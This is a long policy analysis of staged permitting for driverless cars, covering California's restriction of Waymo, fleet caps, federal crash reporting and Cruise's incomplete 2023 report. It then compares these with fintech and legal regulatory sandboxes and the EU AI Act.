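The episode shows that a regulator can use the new power quickly and will do so before anyone is hurt. A full suspension would have been hard to justify over incidents with no injuries or collisions, and it would have ended the driverless service on city streets where Waymo's record is good. The DMV was slower to tell the public, which learned of the order on November 17, almost a week after it took effect.

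Waymo's case also shows a weakness in how restrictions end. A company asks the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it fixed the problem, and the DMV must lift it once satisfied. Waymo's spring fix was good enough for the service to resume but did not stop the incursions. For the second fix, the DMV could ask for a clean record in the situations that caused the trouble as well as an explanation of the repair.

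Waymo could build such a record quickly. Suppose the old software entered a closed work zone once every 100,000 freeway miles. By the 3/*n* rule, Waymo would need about 300,000 miles without an incursion to show that the new software does better. Fifty cars with trained specialists, each driving 200 freeway miles a day, would cover that in a month, and Waymo could shorten it by sending them past known roadworks. If a specialist took over at the last moment, engineers could still see that the car was about to enter the zone. This part of the data gap is therefore small, since Waymo can still test on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

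Waymo stopped its freeway service outside California to "evaluate our performance", Paoletto reported. The company did not explain why it needed to stop everywhere to do that, but it had good reasons to. A serious crash in a Phoenix work zone would have made it harder to persuade California that the fault was fixed. California can also immediately suspend cars whose driving system is under an open federal recall, so a company can lose its permission in one state because of a fault that appears in another. A developer with a valuable permit in a strict state therefore has a reason to be careful elsewhere.

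As of November 18, according to Potter, the DMV had given no timeline for lifting the restriction.

### Fleet caps, authorizations and exemptions

Nevada limits fleet size, which California's list of changes leaves out. Its first-year permissions around Las Vegas allow Tesla 5,000 driverless cars and Waymo 1,000. A cap limits how much harm a bad system can do and how many cars can fail together, while still letting the developer learn. A one-year cap also sets a natural date to review the results.

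But Nevada's caps did not follow the companies' records. When the state decided in August, Tesla had driven at most about a million miles without a monitor, less than 1 percent of Waymo's driverless total. If each of Tesla's 5,000 cars drove 150 miles a day, the fleet would cover more than that million miles in two days. The caps may reflect how many cars each company asked to run. If so, the public can learn about business plans from them, but little about safety. A cap that began at a few hundred cars and grew with the company's record would be closer to staged permitting, and would give Tesla a reason to publish a better record.

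Texas requires less before a company starts. Under a 2025 law, a company needs state authorization to run a commercial driverless service, but it certifies for itself that its vehicles can obey traffic law and come to a safe stop if the system fails. The state can suspend or restrict the authorization if the vehicles endanger the public. Texas sets no mileage requirement, so it learns most about a system after the cars are on the road. The law is still an encouraging sign, because a state that had attracted developers with light rules added a permission it can take away. Tesla and Aurora have kept operating there.

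The federal exemption that Zoox received in July 2026 expires after two years, while a deployment permit from the California DMV stays valid until the state acts against it or the company gives it up. An expiry date means the company has to make its case again, which is a useful safeguard when the agency has too few staff to watch every company. But a company can avoid needing the exemption by certifying that its car already complies, as Tesla did with the Cybercab.

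These permissions also differ widely in scale. The following figures assume that every car drives 150 miles a day:

| Permission | Cars | Miles a year |
|---|---|---|
| Failed D.C. bill, per operator | 200 | 11 million |
| Waymo in Nevada, first year | 1,000 | 55 million |
| Current federal exemption limit | 2,500 | 137 million |
| Tesla in Nevada, first year | 5,000 | 274 million |
| SELF DRIVE Act's exemption limit | 90,000 | 4.9 billion |

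A manufacturer at the current federal limit would drive about 274 million miles in two years, almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock's test for deaths requires. The limit is therefore high enough for a developer to learn nearly everything a regulator would want to know before a wider release, except how a very large fleet fails.

### What the SELF DRIVE Act would change

The SELF DRIVE Act's limit of 90,000 cars would produce the same evidence in about three weeks. The risk depends on how long the government takes to respond to bad news, so a regulator that can act faster can safely allow a larger fleet. Suppose a car were twice as deadly as a human driver, and NHTSA took three months to establish this and get it off the road. In that time, 90,000 cars would cause about 13 more deaths than human drivers would over the same distance, while 2,500 cars would cause fewer than one extra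 death.

Automatic approval after a year, which Brooks opposed, would protect developers from an agency that never answers. But an agency with too few staff would then approve cars it had not finished reviewing. A shorter automatic permit for a few hundred cars would protect developers from the same delay at much less risk.

According to Sidley, the bill would also bar states from restricting the introduction of automated driving systems into interstate commerce where the manufacturer has developed a safety case. California could probably no longer require a company with a safety case to drive 50,000 miles before entering the state. It is less clear whether the DMV could still order cars off freeways after they had arrived, and Sidley expects difficult questions about what authority states would keep.

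A national rule would stop developers from escaping strict states, which is partly why Farrah and Koopman both want one. But California took only six days to restrict Waymo after the Highway 101 incident, and NHTSA, with its small staff and national workload, would struggle to act that quickly. Congress could set one national standard for entering the market and let states keep the power to restrict fleets already on their roads. Developers would then have little to gain by choosing a lenient state, and states could still respond to faults on their own freeways.

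A House panel advanced the bill in February 2026. In May, Sidley considered its prospects uncertain, and Congress had not passed it by early December.

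## Do incident reports give regulators what they need?

Staged permits work only if the regulator hears about failures. California's regulator can restrict a fleet within days, but only after learning what the fleet did. Incident reports also let companies learn from each other's mistakes. If Waymo reports that its cars drove into closed freeway lanes, Zoox can stage a closed lane on a test track and see whether its own cars do the same, rather than risk finding out on a freeway. Sharing reports also narrows the data gap that a deployment limit creates, because a company held to 200 cars can still learn from the failures of a much larger fleet.

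### The federal reporting order

NHTSA gets most of its crash reports on automated driving and driver assistance systems through its Standing General Order, first issued in June 2021. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that under the older rules, manufacturers reported deaths and injuries only every three months and only when somebody alleged a defect, and that the reports did not identify cars with these systems.

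The order binds only the companies it names, 106 of them as of May 2026, from Ford to small start-ups. They must report crashes on public roads if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, whoever was at fault. NHTSA has loosened the deadlines and thresholds since 2021:

| Type of crash | From 2021 | From 2023 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital trip, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days |
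| Airbag deployed | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days for automated driving, no report for driver assistance |
| Minor crash, automated driving | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, if damage exceeds $1,000, the automated car hit something, or no other vehicle was involved |
| Minor crash, driver assistance | No report | No report | No report |

Companies had complained that the one-day reporting deadline forced them to keep staff on call through weekends and holidays, and NHTSA conceded that its own follow-up often began several days later. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* reports that there had been talk of repeal. The agency lost little by extending the deadline to five days, but it lost more by no longer requiring reports of minor crashes in which another vehicle hits the automated car. Most of these crashes are the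 other driver's fault, but a car that often stops for no reason will also be rear-ended often, and a cluster of minor crash reports might have revealed that.

NHTSA reviewed the order in the spring of 2026 and did not change it. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes 14 public comments, most of which supported the order but asked for changes. The order lapses in April 2028 unless the agency renews it. NHTSA plans to write it into permanent regulations, which Sidley expects may expand what companies must report.

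### What the reports leave out

The order does not require companies to report how far their cars drove. NHTSA expects about 2,800 five-day reports a year on automated driving and 3,700 on driver assistance, but without mileage, nobody can use those counts to tell which is safer. NHTSA rejected requests to add mileage, calling the order "an early-warning mechanism" for defects and saying it could ask for mileage when it investigates a company.

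That is a fair answer if the only aim is to find defects, since several crashes with the same cause are worth investigating however many miles the fleet has covered. But a regulator deciding whether to let a fleet grow needs to know the number of crashes per mile. Reporting mileage would probably add little work for companies that run their own fleets, because they already track it. NHTSA assumes that 67 companies will report on automated driving and that each crash report takes two hours. If a monthly mileage report took as long, it would add about 1,600 hours a year to the 19,200 that the whole order now requires. Carmakers would find it harder to count miles driven with driver assistance on, because many of their cars don't send that data back.

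A company that records less has less to report, because it must report the crashes it learns of but doesn't have to look for others. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with good data links may report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. This probably explains part of Tesla's high counts. But even Tesla misses some crashes. When NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it noted that Tesla mostly received data from crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, and that airbags deploy in only about 18 percent of crashes reported to police. Airbags often don't deploy when a car hits a pedestrian, so the data may miss some of the crashes that matter most.

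The reports can also be duplicated, mislabeled or incomplete. Before 2025, a carmaker, a software developer and an operator might each report the same crash. Now one report is usually enough, but updates still produce several versions, and a wrong vehicle number can stop NHTSA from matching them. Some companies labeled driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse. First reports often lack detail because companies must file them before checking the facts.

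The reports omit dangerous events that don't end in a crash. Federal investigators took up two Waymo problems in 2026. On January 23, a Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, and the order required the company to report it within five days. Waymo's cars in Texas also drove past school buses that had stopped with their lights on, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). If they hit nobody, the order required no report. Waymo says the freeway incursions that led California to restrict it caused no collision, so the order didn't cover those either. California now collects some of this information itself, including reports of stuck cars, but NHTSA decided that reporting near misses would burden companies too much.

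### The redacted narratives

Each report includes a short account of what happened. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company may ask the agency to keep that account confidential, along with the software version and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. The company is supposed to mark only the specific words that need protecting, but NHTSA withholds any properly marked text until its chief counsel decides on the claim.

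Tesla was the only operator of automated cars to black out every crash account in full. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reported that the company released all 17 accounts in May 2026, and found that the software was not at fault in most of the crashes. Tesla had therefore been hiding a record that was better than its crash count suggested. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that a remote operator was driving in at least two of the crashes. Rivals that use remote operators could have learned from those crashes months earlier if the accounts had been public.

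Tesla was not as open about its customers' cars. In June, Senator Markey's office publicly complained that Tesla was still routinely redacting its reports on crashes involving Full Self-Driving, and asked why NHTSA allowed it. NHTSA had said in May that it would keep reviewing confidentiality claims, but that federal law barred it from sharing confidential text with anyone else, including state governments. A state deciding whether to give Tesla a permit would therefore have to get the redacted text from Tesla.

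### What regulators did with the reports

Even with these gaps, the reports help NHTSA find faults. In May 2026 it opened an investigation of Avride, a robotaxi developer, after identifying 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. The cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for traffic and struck objects partly blocking the lane. Each car had a safety monitor in the driver's seat. In August, three and a half months after the investigation opened, Avride recalled 223 vehicles to correct the software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Avride said its incidents had become steadily less frequent relative to mileage, but outsiders can't check this from the federal reports.

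In September, NHTSA also began investigating comma.ai, whose openpilot software adds driver assistance to ordinary cars. Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that the cars had run into stopped vehicles. The order names comma.ai, so the company's reports may have alerted the agency, but NHTSA also follows press coverage and drivers' complaints.

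The agency's broadest demand of 2026 concerned events that the order mostly does not cover. On July 8 its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars obstructing emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison rejected the excuse that such scenes are rare. He called the failure "a functional insufficiency" and told companies to meet with the agency by the end of the month and present solutions.

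Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) noted that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews can face fines or jail, but that it was unclear how NHTSA would punish a company. It was also unclear how the agency would tell whether the problem was shrinking. A car that blocks a fire engine without touching it never appears in the crash data, so NHTSA would have to depend on fire departments, news reports and the companies.

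Morrison's planned rules for how automated cars behave could help. In a Bloomberg interview republished by Claims Journal, he said the agency wants tests of specific driving skills and aims to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. The plan also includes measures to predict and track safety outcomes, according to the regulatory agenda published by the Office of Management and Budget. Tracking those outcomes would be hard without mileage data.

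### What Cruise left out

Cruise's reporting of a 2023 crash is the best-known case of a developer giving regulators an incomplete account. On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled toward the curb, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

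Cruise met NHTSA, the California DMV and city officials the next day. More than 100 of its employees already knew about the dragging, according to a review the company later commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The review found that Cruise had meant to play the full video and let officials see the dragging for themselves, but a bad internet connection interrupted the video and nobody mentioned the dragging. The DMV said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA. Its managers were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first collision.

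The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars to correct the software, and its chief executive resigned. In December it cut about a quarter of its staff.

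Cruise later paid small fines, including $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement with federal prosecutors, in which it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. Quinn Emanuel had found no proof that employees intended to deceive anyone. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. By then, Cruise had gone more than a year without carrying passengers in driverless cars, which probably made it harder to compete.

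If Cruise had described the dragging on the first day, it might well have faced a recall and a shorter suspension, because a software update fixed the fault within weeks. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than $2.1 million in fines did, so the case supports making permits depend on candid reporting.

But a regulator that can take away a permit also gives companies a reason to hide bad news. Suppose a company loses one month of service if it reports an incident honestly and 12 months if it is caught hiding it. If the company cares only about lost service, it does better by hiding the incident only when the chance of getting caught is below one in 12, or about 8 percent. If an honest report leads to a loss of six months, it does better by hiding the incident whenever that chance is below 50 percent. A regulator can therefore encourage honest reporting by going easier on faults that companies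 report promptly, and California's new power to restrict part of a fleet makes this easier than it was in 2023.

Cruise was almost certain to get caught, given the number of employees who knew, the emergency crew at the scene and the victim herself. But when a car runs a red light on an empty street at night, there are no witnesses. To make it risky for companies to hide that kind of failure, regulators need to check some of the companies' records, including records of incidents they considered too minor to report.

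### Would aviation's system work for driverless cars?

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The FAA responded by setting up a system for reporting mistakes and near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days usually avoids a penalty, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports.

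Aviation regulators protect people who report mistakes because often nobody else knows what happened. If a pilot misreads a chart and recovers, the regulator won't hear about it unless it promises leniency. A driverless car records its own mistakes, so its developer usually has the evidence already. Offering the company leniency would yield less information, and the public could no longer compare companies.

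The system would suit the companies' employees much better. Robbie Miller sent his warning about Uber's damaged test cars to the company's executives. Former Tesla workers who labeled video told Reuters that they had seen footage of cars nearly hitting children. A confidential channel outside the company would let people like them report problems without going to their bosses or the press. An agency without the power to punish anyone would be the best place for it, for the same reason that NASA was.

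Airlines also share information as companies, although they compete for passengers. Since 2007 they have pooled flight data through a program that MITRE, a nonprofit, runs for the FAA. An airline can compare itself with the industry but cannot see a named rival's record. Driverless car companies would find this harder because so few of them run cars without a driver that rivals could often guess whose car was in a report. Airlines also avoid advertising that they are safer than one another, while Waymo publishes its safety record partly to win over the public and regulators.

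Companies could most easily share descriptions of situations that confused their cars, such as wet concrete or a dark traffic signal, because these would warn others without revealing how the software works. The national data repository that Farrah supports could hold these warnings, while reports of serious crashes would stay public and name the company.

### Do reporting duties drive developers away?

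Crash reporting costs too little to drive any company away. NHTSA estimates that the federal order requires about $2.4 million a year in labor across the industry, or about $22,000 per company. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, carmakers' main trade group, requested a minor change, five business days instead of five calendar days to report serious crashes, and NHTSA refused. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supported the order's three-year extension.

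Publicity is a stronger deterrent, especially for a company whose cars fail often. Uber and Tesla both kept much of their driving outside California's reporting rules, though neither cited embarrassment as the reason. A national order makes this less useful, because a company that moves from California to Texas must still report to NHTSA. If the order had existed in early 2018, Uber would have had to report its Arizona crashes, including minor ones, though not how often its safety drivers had to take over.

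Companies can still reduce their federal duties by relabeling a product as driver assistance, because they have to report fewer crashes for it. NHTSA defends the difference on the grounds that automated driving systems do the whole driving task. The gap matters most for paid services that use driver-assistance (Level 2) cars, like Tesla's in the Bay Area. NHTSA considered separate rules for ride-hailing and decided against them for now. Requiring every company that sells rides to file the same reports would remove this reason to choose Level 2.

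Publishing crash counts without mileage probably discourages openness more than the duty to report does. Waymo files many reports because it drives far more than its competitors, and a reader who sees only the count could mistake it for the most dangerous company on the road. Waymo can correct this by publishing its own mileage, but a smaller company with a good record may lack a safety team that can produce a comparison people trust. If NHTSA published miles beside crashes, careful companies would have less to fear from reporting everything.

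## What regulatory sandboxes in finance achieved

In a regulatory sandbox, the regulator helps plan a product's trial and follows it to the end, whereas a regulator that relies on incident reports learns about a product after something has gone wrong. In theory, a start-up that can't yet get a full license can then legally learn from real customers, so it has less reason to test without permission or move abroad. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first sandbox for financial technology (fintech) in 2016, and its record is the best studied.

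### How the British sandbox works

At first the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) ran two six-month test periods a year, but since August 2021 it has taken applications all year round. To get in, a company must show that its product belongs to or supports financial services in Britain, that the product is genuinely new, that customers stand to benefit, and that the company needs the sandbox and is ready to test. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) reports 146 applicants for the first two periods. The FCA accepted 50 of them, and 41 had finished a test or were running one.

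The FCA can waive rules or promise not to take enforcement action, but it most often used restricted authorization, a license that covers only the activities and volumes in the company's test plan. This works like a confined area or a fleet cap for cars. The company must still meet the conditions for a license, scaled to the size of the test, and some companies couldn't. Start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance, for example, often had to work with an established insurer instead. Other companies never got started because banks refused to open accounts for them.

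Each company gets a case officer, who helps design the test and its safeguards. Every company must have an exit plan, so that it can close the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. Other safeguards depend on the product:

- Several companies used digital currencies to send money abroad. In many of these tests, the FCA made the company guarantee a full refund if the money got lost.
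- One company promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend 95 percent of its value without interest. It had to hold extra capital in case it couldn't find buyers.
- Companies offering automated financial advice usually had to have a qualified adviser check the software's recommendations. One sent customers their reports at once but told them not to act until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable.

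When the test ends, the company reports its results to the FCA. Three-quarters of the companies in the first period completed their tests, and about 90 percent of those moved toward a wider launch. About a third of the companies that tested changed their business model significantly because of what they learned. One company ended its test because too few customers signed up. These lessons are useful to a business, but a company can learn that customers want a product without anyone learning whether it is good for them.

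### Did the companies in the sandbox do better?

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) was the first attempt to measure how a sandbox affects its participants. Companies entered the British sandbox in different periods, so the economists could compare firms that had entered with similar firms that had not. A boom in fintech investment would lift both groups, so it should not distort the comparison. They found that entering raised the capital a company attracted by 15 percent and increased its chance of raising any by half, for example from 10 percent to 15 percent. Participants were also more likely to survive and to file patents.

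An earlier version, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), offers some evidence of how this happened. Smaller and younger companies gained most, and more of the money came from first-time and foreign investors, who would know least about a British start-up. Companies whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, which suggests the case officers' guidance helped, since these executives needed it least.

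Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) reached a different conclusion in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*. They matched each sandbox company with a high-growth start-up of the same age and industry, and also compared the sandbox companies before and after entry.

| Companies | Share of quarters in which they raised capital |
|---|---|
| Matched start-ups outside the sandbox | 12.8 percent |
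| Sandbox companies before entry | 19.6 percent |
| Sandbox companies after entry | 16.2 percent |

The sandbox companies raised money more often than the others, but this was already true before they entered. They also had more employees than their matches, but Hellmann and colleagues found no sign that they grew faster after entry.

Selection could explain this pattern. The FCA turned away about two-thirds of applicants and accepted those with new products that were ready to test, and investors like the same qualities. A comparison of companies inside and outside the sandbox would then show a large advantage even if the sandbox had no effect. Cornelli and colleagues' design controls for differences between companies that stay the same over time, but not for all the effects of timing. A company becomes ready to test at about the same stage as it becomes ready to look for investors, so its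 funding might have risen that year anyway.

The comparison by Hellmann and colleagues also has weaknesses, chiefly that its fundraising analysis includes only 38 sandbox companies. But the small sample probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Their estimate ranges from a fall of about 8 percentage points in the quarterly chance of raising money to a rise of about 6. A 50% increase on the companies' earlier rate would be nearly 10 points, which is outside that range. Hellmann and colleagues attribute part of the difference to method, because Cornelli and colleagues allowed the sandbox's effect to vary with a company's characteristics.

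Admission to a sandbox may also help a company simply by signalling the regulator's approval. Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, points out in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) that Cornelli and colleagues don't rule out this explanation. She worries that, if so, regulators are picking winners. But a sign of approval also gives companies a reason to accept supervision, as Pennsylvania found when every developer testing there applied for its voluntary permit.

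Hellmann and colleagues found clearer gains among companies that never entered. After a company joined the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more of its competitors raised money a year later. The effect was statistically significant at only some of the time lags they tested, and the FCA may have been accepting companies from industries that were about to grow. Still, the effect is plausible, because rivals can copy what a company learns about the rules more easily than what it learns about its product. For example, when the first regulated equity crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could qualify through short online tutorials and quizzes, later platforms knew that the regulator would probably accept the same arrangement.

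### What happened to the customers?

Both studies measure what happened to companies but not harm to customers. The FCA's own report records that every test followed the standard safeguards, but gives no count of complaints or of customers who lost money. As Allen observes, evidence that sandboxes help the firms inside them doesn't show that sandboxes are good policy.

Utah's sandbox for legal services comes closer to measuring harm. Since August 2020, the state's Supreme Court has let companies try arrangements that the usual rules forbid, such as nonlawyers owning a firm or giving legal help. Participants must report on their services, and customers can complain to the office that runs the scheme. Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel (2025), in *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox*, found 14 complaints in 76,216 services up to January 2024. Nine of them alleged one of the harms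 that the office tracks. That is one harm-related complaint for every 8,468 services. (They put the rate for all complaints at one in 4,011, which would take 19 complaints and not 14, but it is low either way.)

The low count is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that few customers were harmed. The Utah State Bar's *Sandbox Complaint Form* lists failing to exercise legal rights through ignorance or bad advice as a harm, but people who never learn they had a right are unlikely to complain about losing it. If only one harmed customer in a hundred complained, the real rate of harm would be about one in 85. The office's three quality audits found no substantial harm, which is some reassurance, but nobody systematically collects the same data on ordinary lawyers, so there is no baseline.

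The riskiest ideas also went untested. Utah sorts companies by how far they depart from ordinary legal practice, and the only one it authorized in the highest category withdrew before launching. Lawyers, their employees or form-filling software they oversaw delivered about four-fifths of the services. The evaluators work for IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver that developed the model Utah's sandbox is largely based on, so they have some stake in its success.

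Even so, any regulator could copy the basic method of counting every service and every complaint. Without the number of services, 14 complaints would mean as little as NHTSA's crash counts do without mileage. Utah has a separate sandbox law for other industries, which requires companies to report any consumer harm, lawsuits and complaints within 30 days of leaving the sandbox, according to FindLaw. The state can also remove a company immediately on evidence of significant harm.

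### Do sandboxes draw firms away from unregulated testing?

Nobody seems to have measured this effect directly, though it matters most for a data race. Because a sandbox is voluntary, Allen explains, a regulator learns nothing through it from companies whose products already comply with the law, or from those that insist the law doesn't apply to them. Uber insisted on this in San Francisco in 2016, and a sandbox would not have caught it.

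The best test would be to follow the 96 companies the FCA turned away in the first two periods. If most of them dropped the product or got an ordinary license, the sandbox was probably not keeping many companies from unregulated testing. If many launched without permission or moved abroad, the accepted companies might have done the same without the sandbox. Neither British study reports what became of the rejected companies.

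The limited evidence comes from how many companies apply, and in the United States few do. Arizona opened the first state fintech sandbox in 2018. By April 2025 it had one participant and 13 alumni, according to Allen. Part of the problem is the small market, because a state can offer access only to its own residents. Utah's organizers heard from companies that wanted to join but could not build a business on a product they could sell only in Utah.

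Regulators have tried to solve this with cross-border trials. The Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of financial regulators that the FCA helped to found, invited applications for joint tests in October 2020. Twenty-three regulators took part and 38 companies applied. Each company had to qualify separately in every place it wanted to operate, so only nine passed the assessment, and only two reached live testing. The network has not run a second round.

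### Can sandboxes start a race to weaken protection?

Allen (2019), in *Sandbox Boundaries*, argues that sandboxes could themselves become a means of regulatory arbitrage. The argument runs as follows:

1. Governments want fintech companies for the jobs and tax revenue they bring.
2. A sandbox that relaxes consumer protection advertises that a place welcomes them.
3. Online products cross borders, so customers elsewhere bear some of the harm.
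4. Other governments then see less point in keeping their own protections, since their citizens are exposed anyway, and they relax them too.

Allen adds that regulators who have sponsored a company want it to succeed, and so have a reason not to share what they learn with regulators elsewhere. That would undercut the best argument for sandboxes, that regulators learn from them.

Much of this has not happened yet. Allen conceded in 2019 that Arizona's sandbox, then with six companies, was too small to start a serious race. Founders also care about where they want to live and where they can hire skilled people, and customers may avoid a financial product if they think its maker is escaping the rules. In 2018 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a more aggressive sandbox that would have shielded companies from state enforcement as well as the bureau's own. Twenty-two state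 attorneys general objected. By 2022 the bureau had concluded that its sandbox and related programs were ineffective, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *How Regulatory Sandbox Programs Can Promote Technological Innovation and Consumer Welfare*.

Canada's experience with cryptocurrency trading platforms gives critics better evidence, though of a different problem. *Sandbox Fictions* (Sarro, 2025) studied platforms that provincial securities regulators had admitted on special terms. According to Allen's account of the paper, the platforms still couldn't comply with the law when their exemptions were due to expire. The regulators could either shut them down, along with their customers' accounts, or extend the exemptions, and they extended them. The regulators also tended to act on a risk only if it resembled a familiar one or had already hurt people publicly.

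No other country had to loosen its rules for this to happen. The regulators trapped themselves by letting the companies grow. In Britain, most companies with a restricted authorization went on to get a full one. Allen explains the Canadian result by arguing that crypto businesses make their money by avoiding rules that others must follow, so full compliance would have removed the reason for the business. If that is right, a regulator could avoid the trap by asking each company at the start how it will comply at the end, and refusing any that has no answer.

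Defenders of sandboxes reply that the risks come from poor design. Knight, of George Mason University's Mercatus Center, argues that careful design and execution can reduce them, and that doing nothing also does harm, especially to people whom existing banks serve badly. The University of Hamburg's *Research* (2020) describes a proposal by Wolf-Georg Ringe and Christopher Ruof for a "guided sandbox", which EU countries would run with support and monitoring from EU institutions. That would make it harder for one country to win business by lowering its standards.

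*The Legal Innovation Sandbox* (Ford and Ashkenazy, 2022) argues that sandboxes suit legal services better than fintech. Allen draws on this reasoning to oppose AI sandboxes, arguing that the case for loosening rules is strongest in fields that change slowly, while AI is already well funded and changing quickly.

The criticism that sandboxes remove protection also applies to some much more than others. The FCA mostly gave limited licenses to companies that otherwise would have had none, and added safeguards such as refunds, whereas the federal bureau offered two years of relief from the rules and would have let trade associations apply on behalf of their members. Regulators can also learn from companies without relaxing any rules. A 2019 report for the United Nations found that regulators could settle most questions raised by sandbox tests without live testing, often more cheaply through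 an office that gives advice.

### What carries over to AI

The EU's AI Act originally required every member country to set up an AI sandbox, alone or with other countries, and have it running by August 2026. The deadline is now August 2027. A developer will agree on a plan with the national authority and test its system under guidance. If the developer follows the plan in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for breaking the Act, but the developer must still pay for any damage it does to others. The developer will then get a report that it can use as evidence that the system complies. Small companies will normally pay nothing to take part.

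The Act also allows testing outside a sandbox for its listed "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who can have a loan. A developer must submit a plan to the authority and, unless national law requires explicit approval, can go ahead if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. Tests may last six months, and the developer can extend them by up to six more. People in the test must give informed consent, with an exception for some police uses, and may withdraw at any time. The developer must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

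A driverless car could not meet these conditions, because nearby cyclists have not consented and nobody can reverse a collision. The Act leaves cars mostly to the EU's separate vehicle rules, so neither route replaces staged permits.

Capacity is likely to be a problem for the new sandboxes. In the 2019 report, almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had badly underestimated the resources their fintech sandboxes would need. AI authorities will have to cover many fields, including hiring, lending and education, and will need staff who can question a developer's account of its own system. Allen warns that regulators without this expertise tend to adopt the industry's view of the risks. If an overworked office doesn't respond within its 30 days, the test will go ahead without a proper review of the plan.

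Attracting developers may be harder still. The FCA could offer start-ups a license they needed to operate legally. The AI Act does not require most developers to get a license before they launch, so an AI sandbox can offer only advice, protection from fines and a useful report. In return, the developer shows its unfinished system to the authority that could later penalize it. A small company unsure how the law applies might well accept those terms, but a large one with its own lawyers has little to gain. Tesla's reluctance to report its test miles in California suggests that a large company might be reluctant to join.

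Regulatory sandboxes have produced limited results so far. Britain and Norway have run sandboxes on AI and privacy law, and fintech sandboxes in Britain and Singapore have included financial uses of AI. Spain began a pilot in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems and later published guides to complying with the EU AI Act. This work has mostly clarified what the law requires. It doesn't show how often the systems fail in public use, or whether the developers who joined would otherwise have tested less carefully.

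Allen also argues that generative AI is not useful enough to justify relaxing the rules. That claim has held up poorly, since models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. Allen's doubts about what regulators learn from volunteers do not depend on this claim.

### Why a refund makes a difference

Financial losses are unusually easy to repay. Suppose a sandbox lets 500 customers each have up to $200 in transit at a time through a new payment service. Together they can lose at most $100,000, and the regulator can require the company to set that sum aside before it starts. Everyone would then get their money back even if every transfer failed. The regulator can therefore approve a product that might fail often, and a small test will quickly reveal a high failure rate.

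In a financial sandbox, the limit on size caps the possible loss, and the refund reverses it. A test of cars can also be limited in size, but a death cannot be reversed. Compensation does not restore what a family lost, and the victim may never have agreed to the test. A small fleet makes such a death less likely but no less serious. At the rate for human drivers, the 200 cars in the failed D.C. bill would be in a fatal crash about once every four years. If they were ten times as dangerous, that would rise to more than twice a year.

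A company testing cars therefore has to do more before the public is exposed. Tracks, simulators and safety drivers take the place of refunds in finance, because they catch failures before anyone is hurt. A regulator that acts faster can safely allow a larger fleet, so it can calculate a cap from its own response time. Suppose a regulator wants to expect no more than one extra serious-injury crash before it can act, even if the cars are ten times as dangerous as human drivers. Human drivers have 0.21 such crashes per million miles in Waymo's comparison, so the fleet could drive about 530,000 miles before reaching that limit. If each car drives 150 miles a day, a regulator that can stop the fleet within six days could allow about 590 cars, and one that takes three months could allow about 40.

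Some financial harm can't be refunded either. A customer whose transfer arrives a week late may already have missed a rent payment, and a refund guarantee is worth nothing if the company goes bankrupt. If a product grows so big that its failure would spread to other firms, no deposit will cover the damage. The FCA's method works because its tests are small, so a successful test is weak evidence of how the product would behave with millions of customers in a financial panic.

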